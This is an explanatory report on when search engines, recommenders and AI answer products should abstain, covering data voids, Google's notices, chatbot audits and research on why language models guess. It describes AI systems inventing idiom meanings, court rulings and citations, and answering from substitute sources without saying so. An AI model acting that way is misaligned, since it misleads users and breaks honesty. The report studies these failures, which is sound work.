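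Clicks give some idea of what an operator loses by showing fewer advertisements. Hillard, Schroedl and colleagues (2010), in *Improving ad relevance in sponsored search*, added click history to a relevance classifier. The classifier uses counts of how often people clicked for each pairing of a query word with an advertisement word, so it can learn that "running gear" and "jogging shoes" go together. According to the lecture slides, people clicked the same number of times on fewer advertisements. The slides give changes of 9% in the share of queries with advertisements, 12% in the number of advertisements per query and 10% in the click-through rate. Given their summary, the first two must be falls and the third a rise. Either the removed advertisements had attracted few clicks, or clicks on the remaining ones made up for the loss.

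A relevant advertisement can also come at the wrong moment. The slides describe work by Guo and Agichtein that used scrolling, mouse movements and other behaviour to tell whether people were doing research or getting ready to buy. People clicked on advertisements more than twice as often in sessions the system classified as purchases. Predicting individual clicks remained hard. The F1 score, which is 1 when a system predicts every click with no false alarms, rose only from 0.07 to 0.17.

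Showing fewer advertisements does not always reduce long-term revenue. Google drastically cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages, which substantially reduced its short-term revenue. It estimated that the long-term effect on revenue was about zero, because people learn to ignore advertisements when too many of them are poor.

### Deciding whether to send a notification

An app can send no notifications without leaving an empty slot. Each notification also interrupts its recipient, who can respond by switching notifications off for good. When deciding whether to send one, the app should therefore account for the value of all the later messages she would miss if she did.

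Suppose a useful message is worth 1 point, and each useless one has a 1% chance of making the recipient turn off notifications. If her future notifications are worth 40 points in total, a useless message loses 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 points on average. The app should then send a message only if its chance of being useful exceeds 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. A team that counts only same-day visits leaves out this loss, so it will judge every message with any chance of a visit worth sending.

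A short experiment has the same bias. In one week, it records almost all the extra visits from additional messages, but only a small part of what the app loses from people who switched notifications off. A better test would keep a group of users on fewer messages for months and compare their total use of the app with everyone else's. The real losses depend on the app and its users, so the threshold of 0.29 does not apply generally.

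### When advice makes a person's decision worse

Withholding a recommendation from a professional may make sense even when the recommendation would be informative. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person choosing between a safe action and a risky one, such as a judge deciding whether to jail or release a defendant. An algorithm recommends one of the two. The judge also has private information, for instance from hearing the defendant answer questions in court.

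In the model, a mistake is worse for the judge if she made it against the algorithm's advice. If she releases someone the algorithm recommended jailing and he commits a crime, she may face an audit or public anger. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive this difference from loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains, with the recommended action as the point of comparison.

Let c₁ be the cost of needlessly choosing the safe action and c₂ the cost of choosing the risky one when it turns out badly. Without any extra cost, the judge should release the defendant if the probability of a bad outcome is at most

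c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If the algorithm recommends jail and a mistaken release then costs her an additional Δ, her threshold falls to

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

With c₁ = c₂ = 1 and Δ = 2, the risk threshold for jailing drops from 0.5 to 0.25. A judge who still puts the risk at 40% after considering the advice will jail the defendant, although releasing him would be better on average.

One possible remedy is a third, neutral response of "don't know". In one of their examples, the person and the algorithm each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to at least 1. With the costs above, and with the algorithm using the best cut-offs for each kind of advice, the expected numbers of mistakes per 100 cases are:

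| Advice the algorithm can give | No extra cost | Extra cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| "Safe" or "risky" | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| "Safe", "risky" or "don't know" | 8.3 | 8.9 |

The third response, "don't know", prevents 4.2 mistakes when the person is under no pressure to follow the algorithm's advice and 5.0 when she is. Most of this gain comes from information, because she learns from "don't know" that the algorithm's estimate is in the middle. The other 0.8 comes from relieving her of the pressure.

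Silence can reduce mistakes even when the person would otherwise see the algorithm's full risk score, so that withholding it only removes information. In another example, the probability of a bad outcome is the average of the algorithm's number and the person's own. When the algorithm's number is above 0.5, its score acts as implicit advice to play safe. With an extra penalty of 2, the person then always plays safe, whatever her own number is. This causes about 2.1 more mistakes per 100 cases than the best use of both numbers. If the algorithm withholds its score whenever its number is between 0.4 and 0.6, the excess falls to about 1.1. For a person who felt no extra penalty, withholding those scores would slightly increase mistakes.

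McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings any binary recommendation is worse than none. But if a neutral response adds no penalty, the designer can always find a policy that does at least as well as the person or the algorithm alone.

These results require strong assumptions. The person must know how the algorithm decides what to recommend and when to stay silent, and draw the right conclusions from its recommendations and its silence. She and the designer must want the same outcomes apart from the extra cost. The results on how to set the cut-offs also assume that each party's private information is independent of the other's, given what both know. The assumption that silence is neutral seems the easiest to break, because a doctor who gets no warning may take that as a sign that the patient is fine. The model is theoretical and does not estimate how much a particular hospital's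 doctors would gain from silence.

The wording of the neutral response also affects how honest it is. When an algorithm's estimate is 50%, "no recommendation" is more accurate than "don't know", because that estimate is still information.

### What tolerated recommendations cost

On a video app or in a shop, a weak recommendation mostly wastes the user's time. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this wasted time in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*. They define hesitation as being uncertain and needing more effort to decide whether an item is interesting. They define tolerance as engaging with an item out of curiosity and staying with it after realising that it is unwanted.

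Two surveys run through CSDN, one of China's largest communities for software developers, received 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or that their time had been wasted after spending considerable time on something uninteresting, and 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept happening. The 70% figure is weak evidence of how many would really leave, because people were predicting their own behaviour in answer to a leading question, and developers may not be typical users.

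Zou and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in activity logs from Taobao and from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. On Taobao, they counted a click as tolerance if the shopper did not then buy the product, add it to the cart or save it as a favourite. On Kuaishou, they used the share of each video that people watched. They compared behaviour in one week with activity in the next, for about 143,500 Taobao users and 26,500 Kuaishou users in each of two periods. People with more signs of tolerance in the first week were more likely to be less active in the second.

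This correlation does not show that weak recommendations drove people away. On Taobao, the researchers measured activity by the number of clicks and tolerance by the number of clicks without follow-up. A woman who compares thirty fridges in one week and follows up on one scores high on both. Her other twenty-nine clicks count as tolerance even if she found the comparison useful, and she will probably click less the next week because she has chosen a fridge. On Kuaishou, someone who is losing interest in short videos for reasons unrelated to the recommendations may watch less of each video before she starts opening fewer.

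### Why a tolerated click misleads the training signal

A recommender that learns from clicks treats an item that users merely tolerate as a success. In a hypothetical example, an app shows two videos 1,000 times each. One has a sensational title that its content doesn't live up to, while the other has a plain title and is good.

| | Sensational title | Plain title |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 60 |
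| Viewers who watched as much as usual | 20 | 50 |
| Viewers who left early | 80 | 10 |
| Prediction if every click is a success | 10% | 6% |
| Prediction if early exits are failures | 2% | 5% |
| Prediction if early exits are successes with weight 0.25 | 4.3% | 5.3% |

A model trained on clicks ranks sensational videos first. It also treats each click as a sign that the viewer likes such videos, so it shows that viewer more of them. In Zou and colleagues' survey, 43% of respondents complained that incidental actions had seriously distorted their recommendations.

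The last two rows of the table show the two remedies that Zou and colleagues tested. In the standard loss function, each click adds −log ŷ and each item without a click adds −log(1 − ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted probability of a click. One remedy treats early exits as items without a click. The other still treats them as clicks but multiplies their loss by a weight between 0 and 1, which is smaller the further the share of the video watched fell below the viewer's usual share. Comparing each viewer with her own habits avoids treating every impatient viewer as dissatisfied.

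They tested both remedies on a Chinese video-streaming service with tens of millions of active users. Each of four test groups had 80,000 people and was compared with a control group of similar size over seven days.

| Treatment of early exits | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Failures, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
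| Weak successes, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak successes, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Next-day retention is the share of one day's users who return the next day. It rose on average in all four groups and on 21 of the 28 days, which suggests a real effect. But the daily changes ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The reported averages also don't quite match the daily figures. Group 4's average is reported as 0.58%, but its seven published daily values average 0.78%.

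Zou and colleagues interpret the fall in viewing time as less wasted time. That is plausible, but they did not ask these users whether they were more satisfied, and people also return to apps out of habit. A team that judged the change by viewing time would probably have rejected it.

The experiment changed only the ranking and the app still filled every slot, so it did not test showing nothing. It is still relevant, because a recommender has to estimate whether an item is worth the user's time before it can decide to leave a slot empty. A model that treats tolerated clicks as successes will overestimate this most for the items that waste the user's time. Zou and colleagues also propose measuring a "hesitation tax", the extra time a user spends in a session before concluding that she isn't interested. An operator could use that time to estimate the harm of a useless item in the threshold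 rule.

### Shopping assistants that write their own recommendations

A conventional recommender can only return items from its catalogue. A shopping assistant based on a language model writes text, so it can also name a product that the shop doesn't stock or that nobody makes. If a customer asks for Tarnbrook boots in size 13, the assistant might invent a model name and a price.

The shop can keep the assistant from showing invented products by matching every name it generates to the closest product in the catalogue. But if the closest product is a size 11 boot and the shopper asked for a different size, the shopper sees a substitute that isn't labelled as one. A safer check would compare the product with each condition in the request and let the assistant reply that nothing fits.

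Testers therefore need to measure invented products and missed empty answers separately. Suppose an assistant gets 100 requests, 20 of which no product in the shop can satisfy, and recommends three products from the catalogue for each. It scores perfectly on a test for invented products, even though it has misled 20 shoppers by not telling them that the shop has nothing suitable.

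## What do search engines and AI answer products do when the web has no reliable answer?

Search engines and AI answer products usually return whatever they find on the web, even when it is unreliable. Google has put a warning above poor results, but very rarely. In a test of AI search products in early 2025, most answers were wrong and few products often declined to answer. In a 2026 test, leading chatbots corrected most of the false claims, but in another test, one small error in the question lowered the accuracy of three of four models to between 19% and 55%.

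### Data voids

A web page can match a query perfectly and still be false. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) study search terms for which few or no reliable pages exist. A search for "basketball" has an almost endless supply of good pages, while a search for a random string of letters has none. Data voids fall between these extremes, where the engine finds pages but much of their content is thin or misleading.

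Detectors that measure relevance don't help much when the only pages on a subject are unreliable. Suppose someone starts a rumour that a bakery in Eastmere poisoned its customers, and the only three pages on the subject repeat it. Those pages contain every word of "Eastmere bakery poisoning", so keyword matching, embeddings and cross-encoders would all score them highly. They would also pass Joren and colleagues' test of sufficient context, which doesn't check whether the answer is true. To detect that the pages are unreliable, an engine needs evidence about who published them or whether independent sources agree.

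One of Golebiewski and boyd's cases is Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that almost nobody searched for until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People turned to search engines for news, but few good pages existed about the town or the gunman. Twitter and Reddit users began posting both names alongside "Antifa", a label for militant anti-fascist activists, so that search engines would connect them. Within hours the false claim of a link had reached the first page of results and the suggestions that appear as people type, and journalists were asking whether Antifa was involved. Newsweek attributed the claim to far-right media in a headline, but the results page cut off the attribution. Headlines that denied the claim also helped to spread it.

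News coverage eventually fills a void like this one. Other voids last longer because only one side of an argument uses a certain phrase, so anyone who searches for it finds only that side's pages. People who want to spread a view can publish such pages and then encourage others to search for the phrase. Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting the bad pages would not work, because new ones can replace them until someone publishes something better. They describe data voids as a security vulnerability that needs deliberate management.

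### Searching to check false news

Schools, charities and platforms often advise people to check a doubtful story by searching for it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five US experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). Participants rated popular news articles as "true", "false or misleading", or "impossible to determine". The researchers treated the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers who rated the same articles as correct.

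Studies 1 and 5 compared randomly assigned groups, one of which was told to search. In studies 2 to 4, the same people rated an article before and after searching. The table shows how searching changed the share of "true" ratings, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Study | Comparison | Age of articles | False articles | True articles |
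|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | Up to 48 hours | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Before and after | Up to 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1* |
| 3 | Before and after | 3 to 6 months | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 (COVID-19 only) | Before and after | Up to 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0* |
| 5 | Separate groups | Up to 72 hours | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In study 1, belief in false articles rose by 19% in relative terms, which implies an increase from about 30% to about 36%. In study 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article as false or misleading changed their rating to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their rating in the other direction. Some people may change a rating simply because a researcher asks them twice, but the two studies that compared separate groups avoid this problem and also found an increase.

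Study 5 helps to explain the effect because it used a browser plug-in to record the top ten Google results that people saw. The researchers judged the reliability of news sites using scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates them. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites, but not among those whose results all came from very reliable sites.

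This pattern doesn't prove that the poor results changed people's minds, because participants chose their own search terms, and those already inclined to believe a story may have worded their searches differently. The wording did affect what they found. About 9% of queries consisted of the false article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable link, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches containing that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those containing "famine" alone. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so people who copied it were searching in a data void.

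Searching also increased belief in true articles, mostly those from little-known or low-quality outlets. It therefore seems to make people more willing to believe unfamiliar sources in general, which is often the right response. Based on study 1, searching adds more correct "true" ratings than incorrect ones if fewer than about 56% of the articles are false. Based on study 2, the threshold is about 23%. If someone searches only when a story looks suspicious, the share of false articles among those they look up may well be above the lower threshold.

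*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. In that study, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching the internet, and the average score for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Searching may help more when reliable pages already address a claim, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that this explains their different results.

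### Google's notices and featured snippets

In April 2020, *Getting to great matches in Google Search* (Tucker, 2020) announced a message for US users whose searches had returned no particularly good matches. Google also suggested other searches or ways to reword the query where possible, and left the results on the page for people who wanted to look anyway. Tucker added that the information might not be on the web yet, so users could check back later.

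In 2021, Google added a notice to search results for new topics that few sources had covered. Its example was a search for a UFO filmed travelling at 106 mph. The notice says that the results seem to be changing quickly and that reliable sources can take time to add information. Such a notice would have suited the first hours after the Sutherland Springs attack, when people were better off waiting than rewording their searches.

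In August 2022, Google extended its notices to searches where its systems had low confidence in the overall quality of the results. These notices address the hardest kind of data void, where pages match the query well and have existed for some time but are unreliable. Google stressed that the notice describes the results as a whole and does not mean any particular page is bad.

All three notices label an otherwise normal-looking list of results without removing any, so a mistaken notice does less harm than a mistaken empty page. But users still have to work out which links are unreliable.

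Google went further with featured snippets, the boxes above the results that quote an answer from one page. When someone asked when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, the snippet gave the correct date of Lincoln's death. As in Kaplan's database examples, a true reply implicitly confirmed a false presumption. In August 2022, Google said it had trained its systems to detect false premises better and had reduced the number of snippets in these cases by 40%. When Google withholds a snippet, the user gets the ordinary links but no correction, so she may not learn that the premise was false.

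### How often the notices appeared

Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, measured how often Google showed its notices, using 1.4 million queries from links people had shared on social media to get others to search. They ran every query in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and about 1% produced a notice each time. Almost all of these were the 2020 notice about poor matches. The notice about changing results appeared for two to ten queries per round.

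The low-quality notice appeared for 301 queries (0.021%) in the first round and for 0.015% in the second. It had disappeared by the third, a change the researchers date to around August 2024. They found no improvement in the results that could explain it. The average quality of the sites, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 over the whole period, and many of the queries that had once received the notice still returned poor sites. Robertson and colleagues conclude that Google may have stopped using the notice or made the conditions for it extremely strict.

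The notice was inconsistent even while Google was using it. When the researchers repeated the 301 queries roughly every four hours in June 2024, an average of 3.2% of those with a notice had lost it by the next check. The notice also never appeared when a query restricted the search to one website. Anyone could therefore share a link to a search for "covid vaccine detox" limited to a site with a quality score of 0, and the results would appear without the notice.

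To estimate how many notices were missing, Robertson and colleagues trained a model on the searches that had received one. It classified 1.16% of the results pages in the first round and 0.44% in the second as low-quality data voids, 58 and 29 times as many as Google had labelled. These multiples are uncertain because a model that wrongly flagged just 1% of 1.4 million ordinary pages would produce 14,000 false alarms, and this model flagged only about 16,000 pages in the first round. Humans checked only its 20 most confident predictions.

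A simpler method, which counted every page whose sites had an average quality score of 0.5 or less, gave a similar total of 0.83% of pages in the first round. But only 17.9% of the pages that Google had labelled scored that low, so the average site score and Google's signals measure different things. Both methods support the conclusion that Google left many poor pages unlabelled, though neither gives a reliable count. The percentages also do not apply to Google searches in general, because people had shared these queries for a purpose.

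### AI Overviews and invented idioms

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are summaries by a language model that appear above the links. Users soon shared some strange ones, including an answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" Google (2024) explained that this question was a data void, meaning that hardly any serious page discussed it. The overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website.

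A list of links would have included the same article, but the reader might have seen from the page that it was a joke. Google responded by improving its detection of nonsensical queries, limiting its use of satire and users' posts, and restricting overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful. It also said it aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

Even after these changes, users found in April 2025 that they could type an invented phrase followed by "meaning" and get a confident explanation from an overview. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) gives the example of "you can't lick a badger twice", which the overview explained as meaning that you can't trick someone twice. When the site tried phrases of its own, Google also reported that it had found no results for the exact wording, but the overview above that notice still treated the phrase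 as an established idiom.

The programmer Simon Willison got a similar explanation for "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", a saying he had just made up. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes an overview for "milk the thunder" that cited an article on English phrases. That article explains "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but does not contain the invented phrase. Such a citation is worse than none because it suggests that a source confirms the saying.

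Google told Android Authority that its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited content available, and sometimes show overviews to give helpful context. That goal is reasonable. Android Authority points out in a second article that new expressions appear all the time and people often misremember old ones, so a system can't easily tell an invented phrase from a real one. In either case, Google could state in the overview that it found no record of the saying, then offer a guess at its meaning, labelled as a guess.

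Google also said it had made improvements to keep overviews from appearing in data voids, but it gave no figures. Tests in 2026 show that overviews appear for only some searches, but not whether they avoid data voids. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study from Washington University in St. Louis, covers 55,393 searches on trending topics run in March and April. According to WashU (2026), overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches and only 7.5% of political ones. They appeared for nearly 65% of searches phrased as questions, compared with 9.5% of the rest. Searches that contain a false premise are usually phrased as questions too.

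The researchers also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked them against the cited pages. About 11% were unsupported or contradicted by those pages. Other tests also don't show how the overviews handle data voids. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* reports that Oumi, a start-up, found that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between October and the following February. Its questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers, so giving no answer was never the correct response. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors.

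At least one failure of the older kind persisted. *Google's AI Search is failing kids*, from Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and media, describes a question about what the Supreme Court had ruled "last Thursday" in a case on student data privacy. The court had made no such ruling, but the overview invented a unanimous decision, a defendant and legal reasoning. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* explains that the group ran its wider tests between May and July 2026 on accounts set up as children's. A single example can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that Google had not solved the problem by then.

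### The Tow Center test

An AI search product can also fail when a good source exists but its search does not find it. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight products for this failure in February 2025, as CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes. The researchers gave each product one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten per publisher, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked it to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

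Together, the products answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT answered all 200 queries and got 28% fully right. It identified the wrong article 134 times but expressed doubt in only 15 responses. Some products also invented evidence for their answers. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

Microsoft's Copilot was the only product that declined more often than it answered, turning down 104 of its 200 queries, but it still got only 16 of the other 96 fully right. None of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler, the program that collects pages for a search engine, so in principle it could have found every article.

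Copilot's selective accuracy was therefore about 17%, lower than ChatGPT's accuracy when answering every query. Five in six of the answers Copilot gave were not fully right, which shows that it had no good test for when to answer. This does not prove that it declined the wrong queries, because it might have done even worse on the 104 it declined. Declining still spared users many mistakes, since Copilot gave 80 answers that were not fully right and ChatGPT gave 144. If a fully right answer scores 1 point and any other answer loses L points, Copilot scores higher than ChatGPT when L is above about 0.63.

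The paid products Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 each gave more correct answers than the free version from the same company, but they also had higher error rates, mainly because they declined to answer less often. A customer who counted only correct answers would consider the paid version an improvement.

Some of Gemini's responses in this test were policy refusals rather than abstentions. It declined some queries because the excerpt seemed political, and explained that it could not help with elections and political figures at the time. The Tow Center ran each query only once, and the products have since changed, so the individual percentages are out of date. The task was also unusual, as people rarely paste in part of an article and ask where it came from.

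### NewsGuard's audits

After 2024, chatbots moved away from declining to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares audits of ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while non-responses fell from 31% to 0%. If all the other responses corrected the claim, corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%.

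| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not respond | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |
| Failures, if non-responses count as failures | 49% | 35% |

In the table, false claims nearly doubled, but the company's audits have also counted non-responses as failures, and by that standard the chatbots improved. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. If the chatbots' other answers stayed the same, 14 of the 31 percentage points that used to be non-responses became corrections and 17 became false claims, so the added answers were right about 45% of the time. Giving them was worthwhile only if the harm of a false answer is less than about 82% of the benefit of a correction. Few people would accept that the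 harm is that small for false news about a war or an election.

This calculation is rough because both the claims and the chatbots changed between the two audits. NewsGuard attributes the trend to web search. In 2024, chatbots often declined to answer, explaining that their training data ended too early. Once they could search, they answered from what they found, including sites that propagandists had set up for chatbots to find. This explanation is plausible, but the audits did not compare the same models with and without search.

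The company's audits present each false claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it, for instance by having the chatbot write an article. The chatbot may be right to decline the third kind of prompt. Counting that as a failure treats a sensible policy refusal like an unhelpful reply to an honest question.

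NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells reliability ratings and data on false claims, and its potential customers include AI companies, so it benefits when those companies see false claims as a serious problem. Its figures are still worth considering, but this interest makes independent tests more valuable.

NewsGuard continued its audits in 2026, testing 11 chatbots on ten false claims each time. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) for January reports that the chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, less often than in August 2025 but still well above the August 2024 rate. The fall may partly reflect an easier set of claims, because with only ten, a single claim that every chatbot repeats raises the rate by ten percentage points. The announcement of the May audit, in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), gives no overall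 rate.

### Tests with false premises in 2026

NPR, the US public radio network, ran a test with NewsGuard that gave a more favourable picture and included ordinary search results for comparison. In July 2026, researchers for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had promoted. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true.

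On average, the chatbots corrected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. All six, along with Google's AI Overview, corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. These results are not directly comparable with NewsGuard's own series, because the test had no prompts from people trying to spread the stories.

To count as a correction, a response had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It presented the claim as a report from the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. That was true, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph might have believed the story.

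NPR found that pages of search results failed to challenge the false stories more often than chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries on search pages. The standard for search results was lenient, since a page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood. This makes the chatbots' lower failure rate more impressive, but it also makes the summaries look worse by comparison. Google's summaries corrected most of the stories, but when Microsoft Bing showed a summary, it usually failed to correct the story.

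Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing for fewer than half. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing had failed, Bing no longer showed summaries for them. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the responses marked as failures still offered useful context and links.

A shortage of reliable pages probably explains some of the failures. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's own test, Claude cited state-aligned media more often in responses that failed to correct a story than in those that succeeded.

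Chatbots make similar errors when a reliable source exists but their search misses it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, describes an audit of six AI models. Over two weeks in February, they asked each model 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's news from six regional BBC services, collecting 12,600 responses in total. The best model answered 95.6% correctly. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% occurred because the model found nothing sufficiently relevant. Another 32.7% occurred because it answered from a related source with different facts.

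In the second kind of error, the model answers from a substitute source without saying so. One question in Hindi asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but the model answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. Users who asked in Hindi faced this problem most. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five services, even though the models read Hindi fluently.

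The researchers then changed one detail in some of the US and Canada questions so that each rested on a false premise. The four models tested this way had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. The rates might differ for questions without answer options, since removing the options in a separate check lowered accuracy by 16 to 17 points even on ordinary questions.

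The audit separately measured how often each model pointed out a false premise and how often its final answer was correct. Models that pointed out the false premise did not always answer correctly.

| Model | Pointed out the false premise | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

Gemini 3 Pro detected most of the errors in the questions but still often chose a wrong answer. Grok 4 missed more of the errors, but its search frequently returned the correct facts anyway. A developer who wants honest answers needs to measure both error detection and answer accuracy, because a user who gets the right figure without a correction may go on believing the mistake in her question.

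## Why do AI assistants guess, and can scoring and training change that?

AI assistants guess partly because their first stage of training teaches them to produce plausible text, and partly because most tests give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know". Models decline to answer more often when a test states a penalty for errors or when training rewards declining, but they usually also give fewer right answers. How many right answers are worth giving up depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

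To illustrate guessing, Kalai and colleagues asked an openly available model for the birthday of one of the researchers, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Why next-word training produces errors

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, this stage leads to false statements even if every sentence in the text is true.

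The proof compares writing an answer with an easier task, which is judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can do the easier task, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer. We can accept the answers above a cut-off and reject the rest. Suppose we test this judge on a mixture of half valid answers and half random errors. The model's own error rate when it writes answers then satisfies

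error rate ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid answers and E the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from the statistics of its training text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model misjudges few misspellings and makes few. Birthdays follow no pattern. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model that never read the right one cannot tell them apart.

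The researchers use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts the text leaves out. If 20% of the birthday facts in a large sample appear exactly once, the next fact from the same source has about a 20% chance of being new. A model can memorise every date it has read, even those it read only once, but it has to guess the missing ones, so its error rate in this idealised setting is at least about 20%. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the text repeats them many times.

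The exact bound also subtracts a margin for chance. If 20% of the facts appear once and δ is 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

A model can escape the bound by departing from its training text, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything, which produces no errors but a large δ. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text does not solve the problem, because the gaps in the writers' knowledge differ from the model's.

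Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. Authors mention their publications in many places, so most references should appear more than once in the training text, yet models have often invented references. The researchers suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. Some models are also too simple for their task. An older type predicted each word from the previous two, so after "completely out of" it had no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He", such a model is wrong at least half the time.

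### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

After next-word training, developers train a model further to make it more useful and truthful. They could teach it to abstain at this stage, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of these tests do not penalise errors, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than answering "I don't know".

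To see how common such scoring is, the researchers examined ten tests from four popular leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine give virtually no credit for "I don't know". In SWE-bench, which tests software repair, a failed repair scores the same as admitting that the model could not find one. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

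This small survey covers only the tests that leaderboards display most prominently. HELM, a Stanford collection of hundreds of tests, includes one on social bias in which the right answer is often that nobody can tell. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both flee a bombing, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The survey also does not show that any developer made a model guess more in order to climb a leaderboard. That is a plausible inference from incentives, because developers use test scores to choose data, designs and training methods.

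Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of factual questions mentioned earlier, and their results show how much an accuracy score can leave out. The first three rows of the table are their figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Selective accuracy | 46% | 24% |
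| Score per 100 questions at penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two percentage points higher on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. Deducting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would erase its lead.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a later run in which the instructions did not mention scoring, and GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong. When the researchers told it that errors carried no penalty and that it should always make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave under the original instructions, so it had mostly abstained on questions it could not answer. Guessing also raised its share of right answers above that of o4-mini, which got 20.2% right.

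### Stating the penalty in the question

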